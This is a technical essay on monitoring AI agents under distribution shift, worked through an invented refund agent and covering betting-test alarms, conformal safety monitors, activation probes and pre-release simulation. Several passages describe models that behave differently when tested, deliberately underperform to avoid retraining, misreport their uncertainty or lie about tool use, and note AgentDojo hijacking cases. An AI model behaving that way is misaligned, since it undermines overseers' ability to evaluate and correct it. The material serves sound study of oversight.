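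The main tests used image models that keep updating themselves. As noise gradually increased, the label-free bound stayed close to the one computed with true labels. With the most severe noise, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps for every updating method in the main comparison. It raised no alarm when there was no shift, or on satellite images where the risk rose but stayed within the limit. It also detected a model that had begun to give every image the same label.

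The assumption failed throughout one test, which ran the original model without updates under severe noise. This is the case closest to a deployed policy that stays fixed. The method recalibrates its flagging threshold when the model changes, so a fixed model keeps its old threshold. Zhang and colleagues also used a fixed model in the image test where this monitor raised no alarm.

Neither assumption protects against missed alarms. After the retailer shortens its return window, the agent may approve returns on day 20 as confidently as before, so the number of flags stays the same. The lower bound on the risk is still valid, but it is far too low to raise an alarm.

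### Watching only the inputs

A monitor can also ignore outcomes and test whether recent inputs differ from earlier ones. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) presents such a test for robots that repeat a task. A neural network receives data from two episodes in random order, one new and one held back from the earlier records, and predicts which is newer. After each prediction, the new episode joins the training data, so the network can learn to recognise changes that were absent from its earlier training data.

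If nothing has shifted, the episodes are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order is equally likely. The network's guess is then right with probability one half, no matter how the researchers trained it. The monitor bets on these guesses, much as the earlier tests bet on losses. It multiplies its wealth by about 1.46 when the network is right and 0.54 when the network is wrong. The alarm goes off when its wealth reaches 100, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 1%.

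The monitor needs at least 13 correct guesses to raise an alarm, and it was often nearly that fast. In a flight simulator, an aircraft used a camera to taxi along a runway while day turned to night. The monitor raised an alarm after 14.45 evening episodes on average, compared with 161.18 for a conformal test martingale and 37.44 for a version of the martingale that used features learned by a neural network. Over 100 trials, the monitor never missed the shift, while the first martingale missed it 34 times and the neural network version missed it once. In 300 trials without a shift, the monitor raised two false alarms.

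In a hardware test, a floating robot had to dock with a visual target, and the researchers covered a little more of the target after each episode. The alarm went off at episode 21, and the robot first failed at episode 30. This was a single demonstration, but it shows why someone might monitor inputs even when outcomes are available. Luo and colleagues give the example of a bolt that loosens gradually but works until it falls out, so a loss alarm would not go off before then.

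The test suits gradual changes over many separate episodes. It can miss subtle changes, because with these multipliers the wealth grows in the long run only if the network is right more than about 62% of the time.

The guarantee applies only to alarms raised when nothing has changed, so harmless changes can also set off the monitor. If the retailer redesigns its request form, the network will soon recognise new requests by their layout. It could also tell new requests from old ones by the date on each, unless staff remove it. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a 2025 method by Prinster and colleagues that adapts to mild changes in inputs, which should avoid some of these alarms.

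### Why inputs are not enough

Even knowing the new inputs perfectly isn't enough to determine the risk. Suppose another shop uses a rule that approves every claim with a receipt and refuses every claim without one. In its reference data, 26% of claims have no receipt and the rule is wrong 10% of the time. Later, 42% of claims have no receipt. The table gives two explanations for the increase, with counts per 1,000 claims.

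| | Valid, receipt | Valid, no receipt | Fraudulent, receipt | Fraudulent, no receipt | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference data | 720 | 80 | 20 | 180 | 100 |
| More fraud | 540 | 60 | 40 | 360 | 100 |
| More claims without receipts, same fraud rate within each group | 564 | 129 | 16 | 291 | 145 |

A monitor given only receipts can't distinguish the last two rows, although the risk is 10% in one and 14.5% in the other. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows more generally that nobody can estimate accuracy from unlabelled data without assumptions about the type of shift, and that a method that is right for one type will be wrong for another.

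An operator with good reason to believe one explanation can still use it. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) assumes that only the mix of outcomes changes, as in the "more fraud" row, and tries to detect when it does. Under that assumption, the operator of this shop could infer that fraud had doubled from 20% to 40% of claims. A new return window would break this assumption too.

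### When staff review only suspicious cases

The prediction-powered monitor needs randomly chosen reviews, but staff prefer to check decisions that look wrong. Suppose that in one week the refund agent handles 500 requests without an order number, with an error rate of 11%, and 4,500 other requests, with an error rate of 1%. Staff review 200 of the first group and find 22 mistakes, then review 100 of the second and find 1. The raw error rate in the reviews is 23 out of 300, or 7.7%, although the agent's risk across all 5,000 requests is 2%.

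Weighting each reviewed decision by one divided by its probability of review corrects the estimate. Each review of a request without an order number counts 500/200 = 2.5 times, and each review of a request with one counts 4,500/100 = 45 times. The weighted number of mistakes is 22 × 2.5 + 1 × 45 = 100 out of 5,000, which gives the correct 2%. But the estimate depends heavily on the single mistake found in the larger group. If staff had found none there, the estimate would be 1.1%, and if they had found two, it would be 2.9%.

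The correction for the grader needs the same weights. Suppose the grader is accurate on ordinary requests but overstates the error rate on suspicious ones by ten percentage points. If staff reviewed only suspicious requests and applied the correction to all traffic, they would subtract ten points from the error rate on ordinary requests too, and the estimated risk would be much too low.

These weights work under the same conditions as off-policy evaluation. If reviewers follow unrecorded hunches, the right weights are unknown. If they never review requests with an order number, no weights can correct the estimate. The 500 suspicious requests contain about 55 mistakes, but the 4,500 unreviewed ones could contain between 0 and 4,500, so the risk could be anywhere from 1.1% to 91.1%.

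A worst-case assumption can narrow this range. If the unreviewed requests are no riskier than the suspicious ones, the overall risk is at most 11%. This bound is slightly above the retailer's limit, and it depends on staff correctly judging which requests are suspicious. Reviewing a few ordinary requests at random would test their judgment.

Choosing cases carefully might make better use of a small review budget. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* reports that the earlier prediction-powered methods in its comparison sample cases uniformly. Its own method optimises the sampling, taking account of the predictors' quality and the costs of predictions and labels. But the gain isn't guaranteed. *Who Drifted* cites a 2026 proof by Sfyraki and Wang that, for estimating an average with predicted labels, concentrating on uncertain cases is no better in large samples than a fixed budget.

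Complaints are a biased sample too. Customers complain when they are wrongly refused a refund but almost never when they receive one they don't deserve, so collecting more complaints won't fix the bias. Staff would have to investigate a random sample of approved refunds. A lender has a harder problem, because it can't observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. It could approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject, but it would have to accept the extra losses.

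Late outcomes cause a similar bias if failures appear sooner than successes. A customer may dispute a refusal within days, while a satisfied customer gives no sign. If staff count only the outcomes they have received, nearly all of those outcomes will be failures. Staff can avoid this by waiting until the six-week dispute period ends to score a week's refusals, so the estimate is always at least six weeks old.

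## What must be true for such a monitor to be trusted?

The calculations so far rest on seven assumptions. A worst-case bound computed before launch needs nearly all of them. A loss alarm, which compares the loss on randomly reviewed live decisions with a fixed limit, needs fewer because it measures loss directly in the new environment instead of inferring risk from old data. However, it can only detect harm that has already begun.

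| Assumption | Worst-case bound | Loss alarm on random live reviews |
|---|---|---|
| The reference data contain every kind of case | Needed | Not needed |
| The new environment lies in the uncertainty set | Needed | Not needed |
| The policy is the one that staff evaluated | Needed | Not needed |
| The loss is bounded and measures the harm that matters | Needed | Needed |
| Cases are independent | Needed | Not needed for betting tests |
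| The system and the monitor don't change the data | Needed, unless the set allows for the changes | Not needed |
| Behaviour doesn't depend on being tested | Needed | Needed only if the system can tell which decisions staff will review |

### Every kind of case is in the records

Density-ratio and KL sets exclude any environment with a kind of case that never occurred in the reference data. If the retailer starts selling concert tickets, the density ratio and the KL divergence are both infinite even if only one request in a million is for a ticket, so the new environment lies outside every such set.

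A system can perform very well before it meets situations that its training data doesn't cover. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes an agent that learned to collect a coin in a video game called CoinRun. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall. No reweighting of the training levels could have revealed this failure, because the coin was at the right-hand end in all of them.

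If staff can recognise the new cases, a weaker guarantee is still possible. Let B be the worst-case risk on familiar requests and q the share of new ones. Even if the agent gets every new request wrong, its risk is at most (1 − q)B + q. In our invented example, B is about 8% if only the mix of familiar requests can change. The agent then stays within the retailer's 10% limit as long as no more than about 2% of requests concern tickets.

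Tickets are easy to recognise by their product code, but other new cases may not be. In CoinRun, researchers let the agent hand control to a mentor when something seemed unusual. Two established kinds of novelty detector did no better than asking for help at random. Plaut suggests that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than those researchers usually study.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) explains part of the difficulty. It considers an algorithm that sees only familiar data and must produce a rule for recognising unfamiliar data later. No single algorithm can do this for every possible pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions, even if the two never overlap. Collecting more familiar examples doesn't solve this, because any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many pairs.

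This rules out a universal detector, but not detectors for narrower problems. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) gives a condition that determines whether learning is possible when there is only one pair of familiar and unfamiliar data distributions. Garov and Chaudhuri show that learning becomes possible if a fixed minimum distance separates familiar from unfamiliar data, or if the two don't overlap and one of them has a sufficiently smooth density. In either case, we can't know in advance how many examples the algorithm will need unless the familiar data also lie within a region of limited size.

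Wasserstein sets include new cases, but they are useful only if the loss changes smoothly. Suppose the probability of a wrong decision differs between two cases by at most K times the distance between them. Moving the cases by an average distance r can then raise the risk by at most Kr. If photographs become darker by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and K is 0.4, the risk rises by at most two percentage points. But with a 14-day return window, approving a return is right on day 14 and wrong on day 15. K would have to be 1 per day, so the bound would allow a risk of 100% after an average shift of one day.

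Staff can check their records for such jumps, and finding one proves that K is too small. If they find none, K could still be too small for cases nobody has seen. Plaut's theoretical results rely on similar smoothness assumptions, which he thinks are reasonable in many settings but probably not all.

An agent can't safely explore unfamiliar situations by trial and error. In a problem that Plaut calls "Heaven or Hell", one action leads to a high reward forever and the other to a low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. No algorithm can guarantee a high reward there, which rules out guarantees for agents that learn only from their own actions when mistakes can be permanent. The result doesn't apply if the agent can ask a mentor. Plaut and co-workers prove that such an agent can get closer and closer to the mentor's performance while asking less and less often, as long as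 what it learns in one situation applies to similar ones. The proof requires the agent to measure similarity exactly.

### The new environment is in the set

The next change may fall outside the retailer's uncertainty set, however carefully it was chosen, and the new inputs alone may not reveal this. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* shows that the new accuracy of an arbitrary classifier can be worked out without new outcomes if and only if the assumptions about the shift leave just one possible relation between the new inputs and their right answers. Assuming that this relation hasn't changed is enough, but only for inputs within the range of the old ones, so this solution needs coverage too.

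*Conformal Calibration Transfer* (2026) shows how little anyone can guarantee without new outcomes or assumptions. It studies *prediction sets*, which are lists of answers that should contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A method that achieves 90% under every possible shift must, in the worst case, list at least 90% of all possible answers on average. The right answers might have become completely random, and a list has a 90% chance of containing a random answer only if it includes 90% of the possible answers. If an agent could choose among 20 responses, the list would have to contain at least 18 of them on average.

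Similar limits apply to related tasks. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) finds that useful guarantees for every class of answer also need a restriction on how answers depend on inputs. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives an example in which a learner can't tell which of two features to rely on, because the old and new data differ only in their right answers.

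Some methods estimate accuracy without new outcomes and have done well in tests on many past shifts. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) points out that their users implicitly assume that whatever made the methods work before will hold for future shifts.

All these results concern methods that use no new outcomes, so they don't apply to a monitor that also uses a small random sample of them. If 4 of this week's 200 randomly reviewed decisions are wrong, an exact calculation for right-or-wrong losses puts the week's risk below about 5% with 97.5% confidence, whatever has shifted. This bound does not apply to next week's decisions.

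### The policy has stayed the same

A bound applies only to the policy that staff evaluated. A new model version, a changed instruction, an extra tool or further training produces a different policy. The company that supplies the model may also change it without notice.

Memory is a less obvious case. If the agent keeps notes on earlier customers, the same request may get a different answer next month. The retailer can keep the policy fixed by treating the notes as part of what the agent observes. But the notes are then part of the environment, and the reference data doesn't cover notes longer than any it contains.

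Staff can record which model, instructions and tools the agent uses, and rerun a fixed set of requests to catch unannounced changes. They can also run the old and new versions on the same recent requests. The two versions have the same loss wherever they make the same decision, so if they disagree on 3% of requests, their risks differ by at most three percentage points, apart from sampling error. This comparison needs no reviewed outcomes, but it covers only separate decisions on current traffic. In a long task, changing one step may lead the agent into quite different situations.

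Old records become less reliable for judging a new policy the more it differs from the policy that produced them. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) compares algorithms that learn from fixed records by evaluating a policy and improving it, either once or repeatedly. On one simulated walking task, the algorithm that did this once scored 111, while a version that repeated it scored 76. Repeating sometimes worked better when the records came from random behaviour.

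They attribute the failures of repeated improvement to two causes. Fewer of the records are relevant to the policy as it changes, and repeated improvement favours actions whose estimated value is too high.

The second problem can affect a retailer that never trains a model. Suppose staff try 20 rewritten instructions, each on its own 500 requests, and all 20 have a true error rate of 2%. On average, the lowest measured error rate will be about 0.9%. Staff can correct for this by testing the winner on fresh requests.

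### The loss measures the harm

*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* calls bounded losses its "key restriction". If losses had no maximum, a disaster too rare to appear in any sample could still account for most of the expected loss.

The refund agent's loss can't exceed 1, but this loss counts a wrong €10 refund the same as a wrong €5,000 refund. Staff could measure the money lost instead. With a maximum of €5,000 and 10,000 reviewed decisions, Hoeffding's inequality would then add about €68 per decision to the average cost, which is far too much to be useful. Capping the counted loss at €100 per mistake would reduce that to about €1.36, but the bound would then ignore the part of any loss above €100.

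Some harms can't be traced to any single decision. Plaut mentions harm that arises when several agents interact, even though each would behave safely on its own, but leaves it outside his framework. The retailer's agent and a courier's agent might each follow their own rules correctly and still send a customer back and forth for weeks. Staff would find no mistake in any single reply, so they would need to score the whole episode.

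The agent must also be unable to influence its score. If reviewers rely on the agent's own summary of a case, a convincing summary can hide a mistake, even if nobody intended it to. A second reviewer could check some cases from the original documents. If these checks showed that the first reviewers miss at most a third of mistakes, the retailer could divide its error bound by two thirds, raising it from 3.4% to 5.1%. The correction would fail if a later change made mistakes harder to recognise.

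### Cases are independent

Suppose the 10,000 reviewed decisions came in 100 batches of 100, and the decisions in each batch had something in common, such as a faulty product or a courier strike. In the extreme case, all the decisions in a batch are right or wrong together, so the data contain only 100 independent observations. The margin from Hoeffding's inequality then grows from 1.4 to 13.6 percentage points. This wider margin is valid however closely the decisions within a batch are related, as long as the batches are independent of each other.

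Weaker dependence between cases reduces the effective sample size less. By a standard approximation, n cases in batches of k carry about as much information as n/(1 + (k − 1)c) independent cases, where c is the correlation between two cases in the same batch. With batches of 100 and a correlation of only 0.05, the 10,000 decisions are equivalent to about 1,700 independent ones. Staff can estimate this correlation if they record which decisions belong together. Hidden causes that last for many steps are harder to find, and they can make the bounds for long tasks too low.

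Coordinated failures are more likely when a single model handles every conversation. A phrase that fools the agent once will probably fool it in thousands of conversations, whereas fifty clerks would not all fall for the same trick. The reference data can't show how often this will happen if nobody had discovered such a phrase when the data was collected. A betting test remains valid when failures come in clusters, but most of the damage may occur before staff have reviewed enough decisions to raise an alarm.

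### The system doesn't change its own data

Decisions can have *performative effects*, meaning they change the data the system later receives. Timans and colleagues cite an argument that an effective model *should* change the world, and that distribution shift can therefore be a sign of success.

Suppose the refund agent makes 100 wrong decisions a week, and each one encourages others to try the same trick, which leads to an average of 0.5 more wrong decisions the following week. The weekly number rises towards 100/(1 − 0.5) = 200, or 4% of 5,000 requests. If each mistake led to 0.8 more, the number would rise towards 500, which is the retailer's limit of 10%. If each led to one or more, the number would keep growing until something else stopped it.

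A bound computed before launch covers this process only if the uncertainty set contains the environments that the process leads to. A small trial may not reveal those environments, because too few people deal with the agent for the trick to spread. The retailer could introduce the agent in randomly chosen regions first and compare them with the rest, but news of the trick might spread between regions and make the difference look smaller than it is.

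The monitor can also change the data. If an alarm leads staff to take over the hardest requests, the agent's error rate falls and the alarm may stop, even though the agent hasn't improved. If staff correct wrong refunds before the money goes out, the records may show good outcomes for bad decisions. The retailer should record what the agent proposed and which requests staff took over. Otherwise, the monitor measures how well the agent and staff perform together, which doesn't show whether staff could safely step back.

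A betting test tolerates both kinds of feedback for the same reason that it tolerates dependent cases.

### The system behaves the same in tests and in use

Suppose every test request came from an account with no purchase history, while every real customer has one. If the agent's behaviour depends on purchase history, testing never covered the kind of request it receives in deployment. The policy hasn't changed, but the density ratio is infinite, so the bound doesn't apply. This mismatch can happen by accident. Plaut also describes the change from supervised to unsupervised operation as a distribution shift, one that matters most for a system that only pretends to share its designers' goals.

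*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites research finding that advanced language models can do this better than chance when they read transcripts, though not as well as a simple human baseline. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a distinction between test and deployment prompts in the internal activity of all six models it examined. It also mentions that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model's alignment because the model so often expressed awareness of being tested that the results seemed unreliable.

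The resulting error can go in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it recognises a simulation in which its actions have no consequences. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* adds that a model may deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities if a high score could lead to retraining or withdrawal.

However, a model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) ran eight experiments on 37 open models and found that detecting a test and changing behaviour because of it were only weakly related. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1% between the two settings. The evidence so far suggests that operators should check each system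 for this problem instead of assuming it is always present or always absent.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how misleading a cue could be. Let ε be the probability that the cue appears in a test case, δ the probability that it appears in use, and L the difference in loss when it does. Now compare a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically unless the cue is present. An evaluator draws m test cases at random and sees only the model's outputs. For at least one of the two models, the expected error in the estimated risk is at least

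$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

Suppose the cue appears in one test case in 100,000 but in every live case, and L is 1. With 10,000 test cases, the expected error is then at least 23 percentage points.

This result means that random tests alone can't give reliable estimates when the cue is rare in those tests. As Srivastava acknowledges, it doesn't show that ordinary training produces models with such cues. When the evaluator chooses the test cases, the corresponding bound is (εL/4)(1 − mε), which is only about 0.0002 percentage points in this example and so rules out very little. A stronger result against such evaluators assumes that someone in the deployment environment holds a secret cryptographic key.

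Srivastava also argues that an evaluator with cases from real use can overcome the limit by inspecting the model's internals. Srivastava's figure for how many cases this requires looks too low, because the proof counts every test case towards the estimate of loss on cases with the cue, although few test cases contain it.

Reviewing live decisions avoids the difference between tests and use, as long as the agent can't predict which decisions staff will check, so staff should choose them at random after the agent has acted. Label-free monitors that rely on the system's own stated confidence lack this protection. Plaut concedes that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty, and says his method, which trains agents to ask for help, is not meant to monitor such agents.

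### The cost of ruling out rare disasters

Even if every assumption holds, detecting very rare failures takes a lot of data. If a failure has probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-pn}$. This equals 5% when pn = ln 20, or about 3, so after n cases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n. Srivastava gives the example of an event with a probability of one in 1,000, which takes 2,996 cases to detect with 95% confidence.

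Showing that a disaster happens in fewer than one in a million cases takes about 3 million cases without one. At 5,000 requests a week, the refund agent would need more than 11 years to handle that many.

Allowing for distribution shift multiplies this number. Suppose any group that makes up 1% of requests could become all of the traffic. All the disasters might come from one such group, so the risk in the reference environment would have to be below one in 100 million. Showing this would take 300 million cases, or more than 1,100 years of requests. If staff knew which group it was, 3 million cases from that group would be enough.

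A KL limit makes certification practically impossible. A distribution shift within the limit of 0.084 used earlier could raise the probability of a failure from one in a billion to 0.6%.

Dependence between errors further increases the amount of data needed. If a single fault could make every decision on a given day wrong, the retailer should count days instead of decisions. A year without such a failure shows only that it happens on fewer than about one day in 120.

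Engineers often combine safeguards instead. Suppose the agent makes a disastrous decision once in 1,000 cases, and a separate checker misses one such decision in 1,000. If they fail independently, a disaster gets through once in a million cases, and about 3,000 tests of each without a failure would support the two figures. But if the same forged document can make both fail, the retailer has to test them together, which takes 3 million cases again.

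## Can this be done for language-model agents?

Suppose the retailer's parcel-claims agent is a language model that reads courier documents, calls tools and may work for hours on one claim. (Its figures are still invented.) In principle, an evaluator could model this work as a Markov decision process and search for the worst environment at every step. The closest research from 2026 takes the simpler approach of scoring whole tasks or replaying old conversations with a new model.

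### Translating the terms

An *episode* is one task, from the first request to the last action. The boundary is partly a choice. If the agent fails and tries the same claim again, the retailer has to decide whether the second attempt is a new episode, and this decision affects every error rate it reports.

The *state* includes the text the agent has read, the files it has written, the courier's database and any pending payment. The agent observes only part of this. Two claims can have identical transcripts but be in different states, for example if the courier has lost one parcel and only delayed the other.

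The *loss* could depend on the final answer alone or on the whole run. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) shows how much a loss based only on the final answer can miss. Suppose that in 1,000 claims the agent gives 20 wrong answers, and in another 50 it reaches an acceptable answer from the wrong tracking record. A reviewer who reads only the answers finds a risk of 2%. If relying on the wrong record counts as a failure, the risk is 7%. Those 50 cases cost the retailer nothing today, but the same mistake will lead to a wrong answer when the two records disagree.

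A *distribution shift* can come from the customers, the documents, the tools or the shop's own rules. If the courier's tracking tool starts returning yesterday's data, the environment has shifted even though the claims are the same. A new version of the language model is a change to the policy rather than the environment.

### Why the full calculation is out of reach

Bennett and colleagues' estimator uses how often the agent would visit each state in the worst environment compared with the records. When the state includes pages of text, almost every state occurs only once. A neural network can estimate these relative frequencies by treating similar texts as similar states, but a single "not" in a courier's message can reverse what the agent should do.

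Complete episodes are also scarce. If a reviewer needs an hour to check one long claim, checking 300 would take almost eight weeks of full-time work. If 6 of them (2%) were failures, an exact calculation for yes-or-no losses would put the risk below about 4.3% with 97.5% confidence. With a density ratio of at most five, the worst-case risk would be about 22%, more than twice the retailer's limit.

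Nobody knows the transition rule either, because it depends on the courier's software, the courier's staff and the customer, and the records show only how they responded to the actions the agent took.

The evaluator can still treat the whole task as one decision, limit the shift in a few of its features, or simulate changed environments. Each simplification leaves out some ways a long task can go wrong.

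### Treating a whole task as one decision

If each complete run gets a single loss, the methods for separate decisions apply again. Opoku and Banahene point out that the steps within a run may depend on one another in any way, as long as the runs are comparable. With a 2% failure rate and a cap of five, the worst-case risk is then 10% per task, however many steps the task has.

But a cap on whole runs may be too narrow for long tasks. In the earlier example of a 100-step claim, a change that affected every step made failures more than six times as common, which is more than a cap of five allows.

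A monitor can also use a whole-run score to decide when to interrupt an agent. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple version. After each step, a second model, the verifier, estimates the probability that the output so far is safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this probability falls below a fixed threshold. A step can be a single token, a line of reasoning or a full reply to a user.

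They set the threshold with *conformal risk control*, which uses a separate batch of runs with known outcomes. Suppose the retailer has 199 safe runs and records the lowest score in each. It sets the threshold at the tenth lowest of these scores, so nine of the runs fall below it and would have raised an alarm. If a new safe run comes from the same distribution, its lowest score is equally likely to take any rank among the 200 scores, including its own. The new run raises a false alarm only if its score is among the lowest ten, so the probability is 10/200, or 5%. In general, if the threshold flags k of n safe runs, the false-alarm rate is at most (k + 1)/(n + 1), averaged over possible batches.

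The same method can limit missed detections instead, using runs known to be unsafe. An operator who chooses this has to accept whatever false-alarm rate results.

Schirmer and colleagues tested the monitor on step-by-step solutions to math problems and on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. False alarms stayed within the chosen limits. On the math problems, the alarm came about halfway through the wrong solutions it caught. More elaborate monitors based on sequential tests caught more wrong solutions but took much longer. One of them exceeded its false-alarm limit for one of the two models, probably because its guarantee requires a likelihood ratio that the monitor can only estimate.

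The verifier mattered more than the rule for setting the threshold. With false alarms limited to about 30%, a verifier trained to check mathematical steps caught over 90% of the wrong solutions by Mistral-7B, a small language model. The model's own token probabilities, which take almost no extra computation to use, caught about half. In the conversations, a general-purpose safety classifier never caught more than 80% of the harmful ones, while a verifier trained for that dataset caught nearly all of them in a separate test.

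This guarantee holds only if the calibration runs and the live runs come from the same distribution, and Schirmer and colleagues did not deliberately change the distribution between the two in their experiments. A worst-case assumption, which they did not try, could extend the guarantee to some shifts. If no kind of safe run becomes more than five times as common, the false-alarm rate can rise at most fivefold, so an operator who wants a rate of at most 5% could calibrate for 1%. That would take at least 99 safe runs instead of 19, and the monitor would miss more failures at the lower threshold.

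### From a good score to a usable alarm

Developers often judge a monitor by how well its scores rank runs. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random unsafe run gets a more suspicious score than a random safe one. A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss every unsafe run if its threshold is set to flag few safe ones. Suppose 8% of safe runs score as more suspicious than every unsafe run, and the other 92% score as less suspicious than any unsafe run. The AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold that flags only 5% of safe runs catches no unsafe ones.

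*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a similar result. Its monitors include *activation probes*, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool results contain hidden instructions meant to hijack an agent. The agent, based on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, attempted each case ten times. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 for individual attempts, but with its threshold set to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent had followed the hidden instructions at least once.

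The threshold also has to match the unit the operator cares about. False alarms add up over the steps of a task, as they do over weekly checks. If each step has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one is about 40% likely within 10 steps and almost certain in a 100-step parcel claim. Schirmer and colleagues avoid this problem by calibrating their monitor on complete sequences.

Gao also checked whether the thresholds transferred to new tasks. On AgentDojo, thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10% produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0%, although neither the agent nor the monitor had changed. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, there would have been only about a 0.2% chance of so many false alarms. The two groups had different user tasks, which may be enough to explain the mismatch.

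Thresholds with a confidence guarantee need more data than thresholds that are right on average. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, an operator needs at least 59 independent safe cases, because 0.95^59 is just below 5%. For a limit of 10%, the minimum is 29. In another benchmark, where agents work in a web browser, Gao had only 23 independent safe task templates for calibration. No threshold met either standard, so the monitor raised no alarms, which should not be counted as a false-alarm rate of zero.

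Two other tests went better. One monitor had to recognise high-stakes requests and the other had to predict when a model would refuse to answer. With a false-alarm limit of 5%, monitors that combined internal activity with visible text caught 64% of the high-stakes requests and 72% of the refusals, compared with 38% and 61% for visible text alone. Both combined monitors stayed within the limit but caught less than the 80% that Gao had required in advance.

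These results show that the guarantee holds only for cases like those in the calibration set, even when the score still ranks new cases well. After a shift, an operator would have to collect new safe cases and set the threshold again. The results don't show that activation probes fail in general. The AgentDojo test used one small model and had 38 unsafe cases, fewer than the minimum of 40 that Gao had planned.

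### Following a few features of the task

The retailer can assume, as with order numbers, that only the mix of tasks will change, but its worst-case estimate may then be too low if a tool deteriorates. Suppose 20% of claims need the courier's tracking tool, and the agent fails in 6% of those and 1% of the others. If every claim needed the tool, the risk would be 6%. But if the tool deteriorates and the agent fails in half of the claims that need it, the risk is about 11%, even if their share stays at 20%.

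Opoku and Banahene use features of whole runs in a related way. Their method, ToolChain-CRC, first gives each step a suspicion score between 0 and 1, based for example on whether the retrieved document supports the answer. It then combines the scores:

$$S = 1 - \prod_j (1 - S_j).$$

The agent may finish a task on its own if S is below a threshold. Otherwise, the system intervenes. Conformal risk control sets the threshold so that at most a chosen share of all tasks, 8% in most tests, are both accepted and wrong.

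This score makes a long run look far worse than an equally careful short one. If every step has a score of 0.02, S is 0.18 after 10 steps and 0.87 after 100. Opoku and Banahene also allow a weighted average of the step scores, but with equal weights, one disastrous step in an otherwise perfect run of 100 steps would raise the average by only 0.01.

To allow for drift, the method summarises each run by features such as the request, the retrieved evidence and the pattern of tool calls. Earlier runs count more if they resemble the current ones. If W is the Wasserstein distance between the features of current runs and those of the reweighted earlier runs, and α is the target, the theorem says that with high probability

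$$\text{risk} \le \alpha + L\,W.$$

The main assumption is that, for every threshold, the risk in the two groups of runs differs by at most L times W. This is almost the conclusion, and the proof adds only an allowance for sampling error. The assumption would fail if a tool began to return plausible but false data while all recorded features stayed the same, because W would be zero but the risk could still rise.

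Nobody can measure L for a shift that hasn't happened, so Opoku and Banahene estimate it from earlier data by comparing how much failure rates and features differed between pairs of time windows. They take the 90th percentile of the resulting slopes, so a tenth of the slopes were steeper. They also replace W with the distance between average features, which is never larger than W and can be zero even when the distributions differ. The estimated margin could therefore be too small, and they present it as a warning signal. The exact guarantee covers only future runs from the same distribution as the calibration runs.

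In the audit of this margin, the median value after the shift was 0.675. Added to the 8% target, it would allow a risk of about 75%. The observed share of runs that were both accepted and wrong was only 0.3%, mainly because the system intervened in 97.7% of cases. Since it accepted the other 2.3%, that share could not have exceeded 2.3% under any shift. In this case, counting accepted runs gave a much tighter bound than the theorem, and an operator can count them without knowing any outcomes.

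The most realistic test used an automated agent that retrieved passages from a public question-answering dataset and sometimes called a counting tool. No commercial language model generated the answers. In the second half of the test, retrieval became less reliable and more tasks needed the tool. With a threshold based only on the final answer, the system accepted wrong answers in 35.5% of all tasks. With a threshold based on whole runs but not adapted to drift, the rate was 22.9%, nearly three times the target. The full method reduced it to 5.5%, but intervened in 86.4% of tasks. If these figures follow the paper's definition of risk, about 40% of the answers the full method accepted were wrong.

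ToolChain-CRC also has an anytime alarm that uses a betting test like those described earlier. Its false-alarm guarantee can hold under any shift that leaves the risk within the target, but only if each bet uses the true loss. While the agent is still working, the system has only its own suspicion scores, which may become less accurate after the same shift. The retailer could apply the alarm to completed, audited runs. To use it during a run, the retailer would need evidence that the scores don't overstate the risk on average. The experimental results don't include how often the alarm was false or how long it took to go off.

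### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A developer can also estimate how a new model will behave before releasing it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes a random sample of recent conversations with an older model, removes everything after a user's message and lets the new model write the next response. Another model then grades the responses for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour. After the release, the company grades real conversations in the same way and compares the rates of unwanted behaviour with its estimates.

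The table gives six of the 20 results for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 responses. "Calculator hacking" means the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information.

| Behaviour | Previous model, observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
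| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
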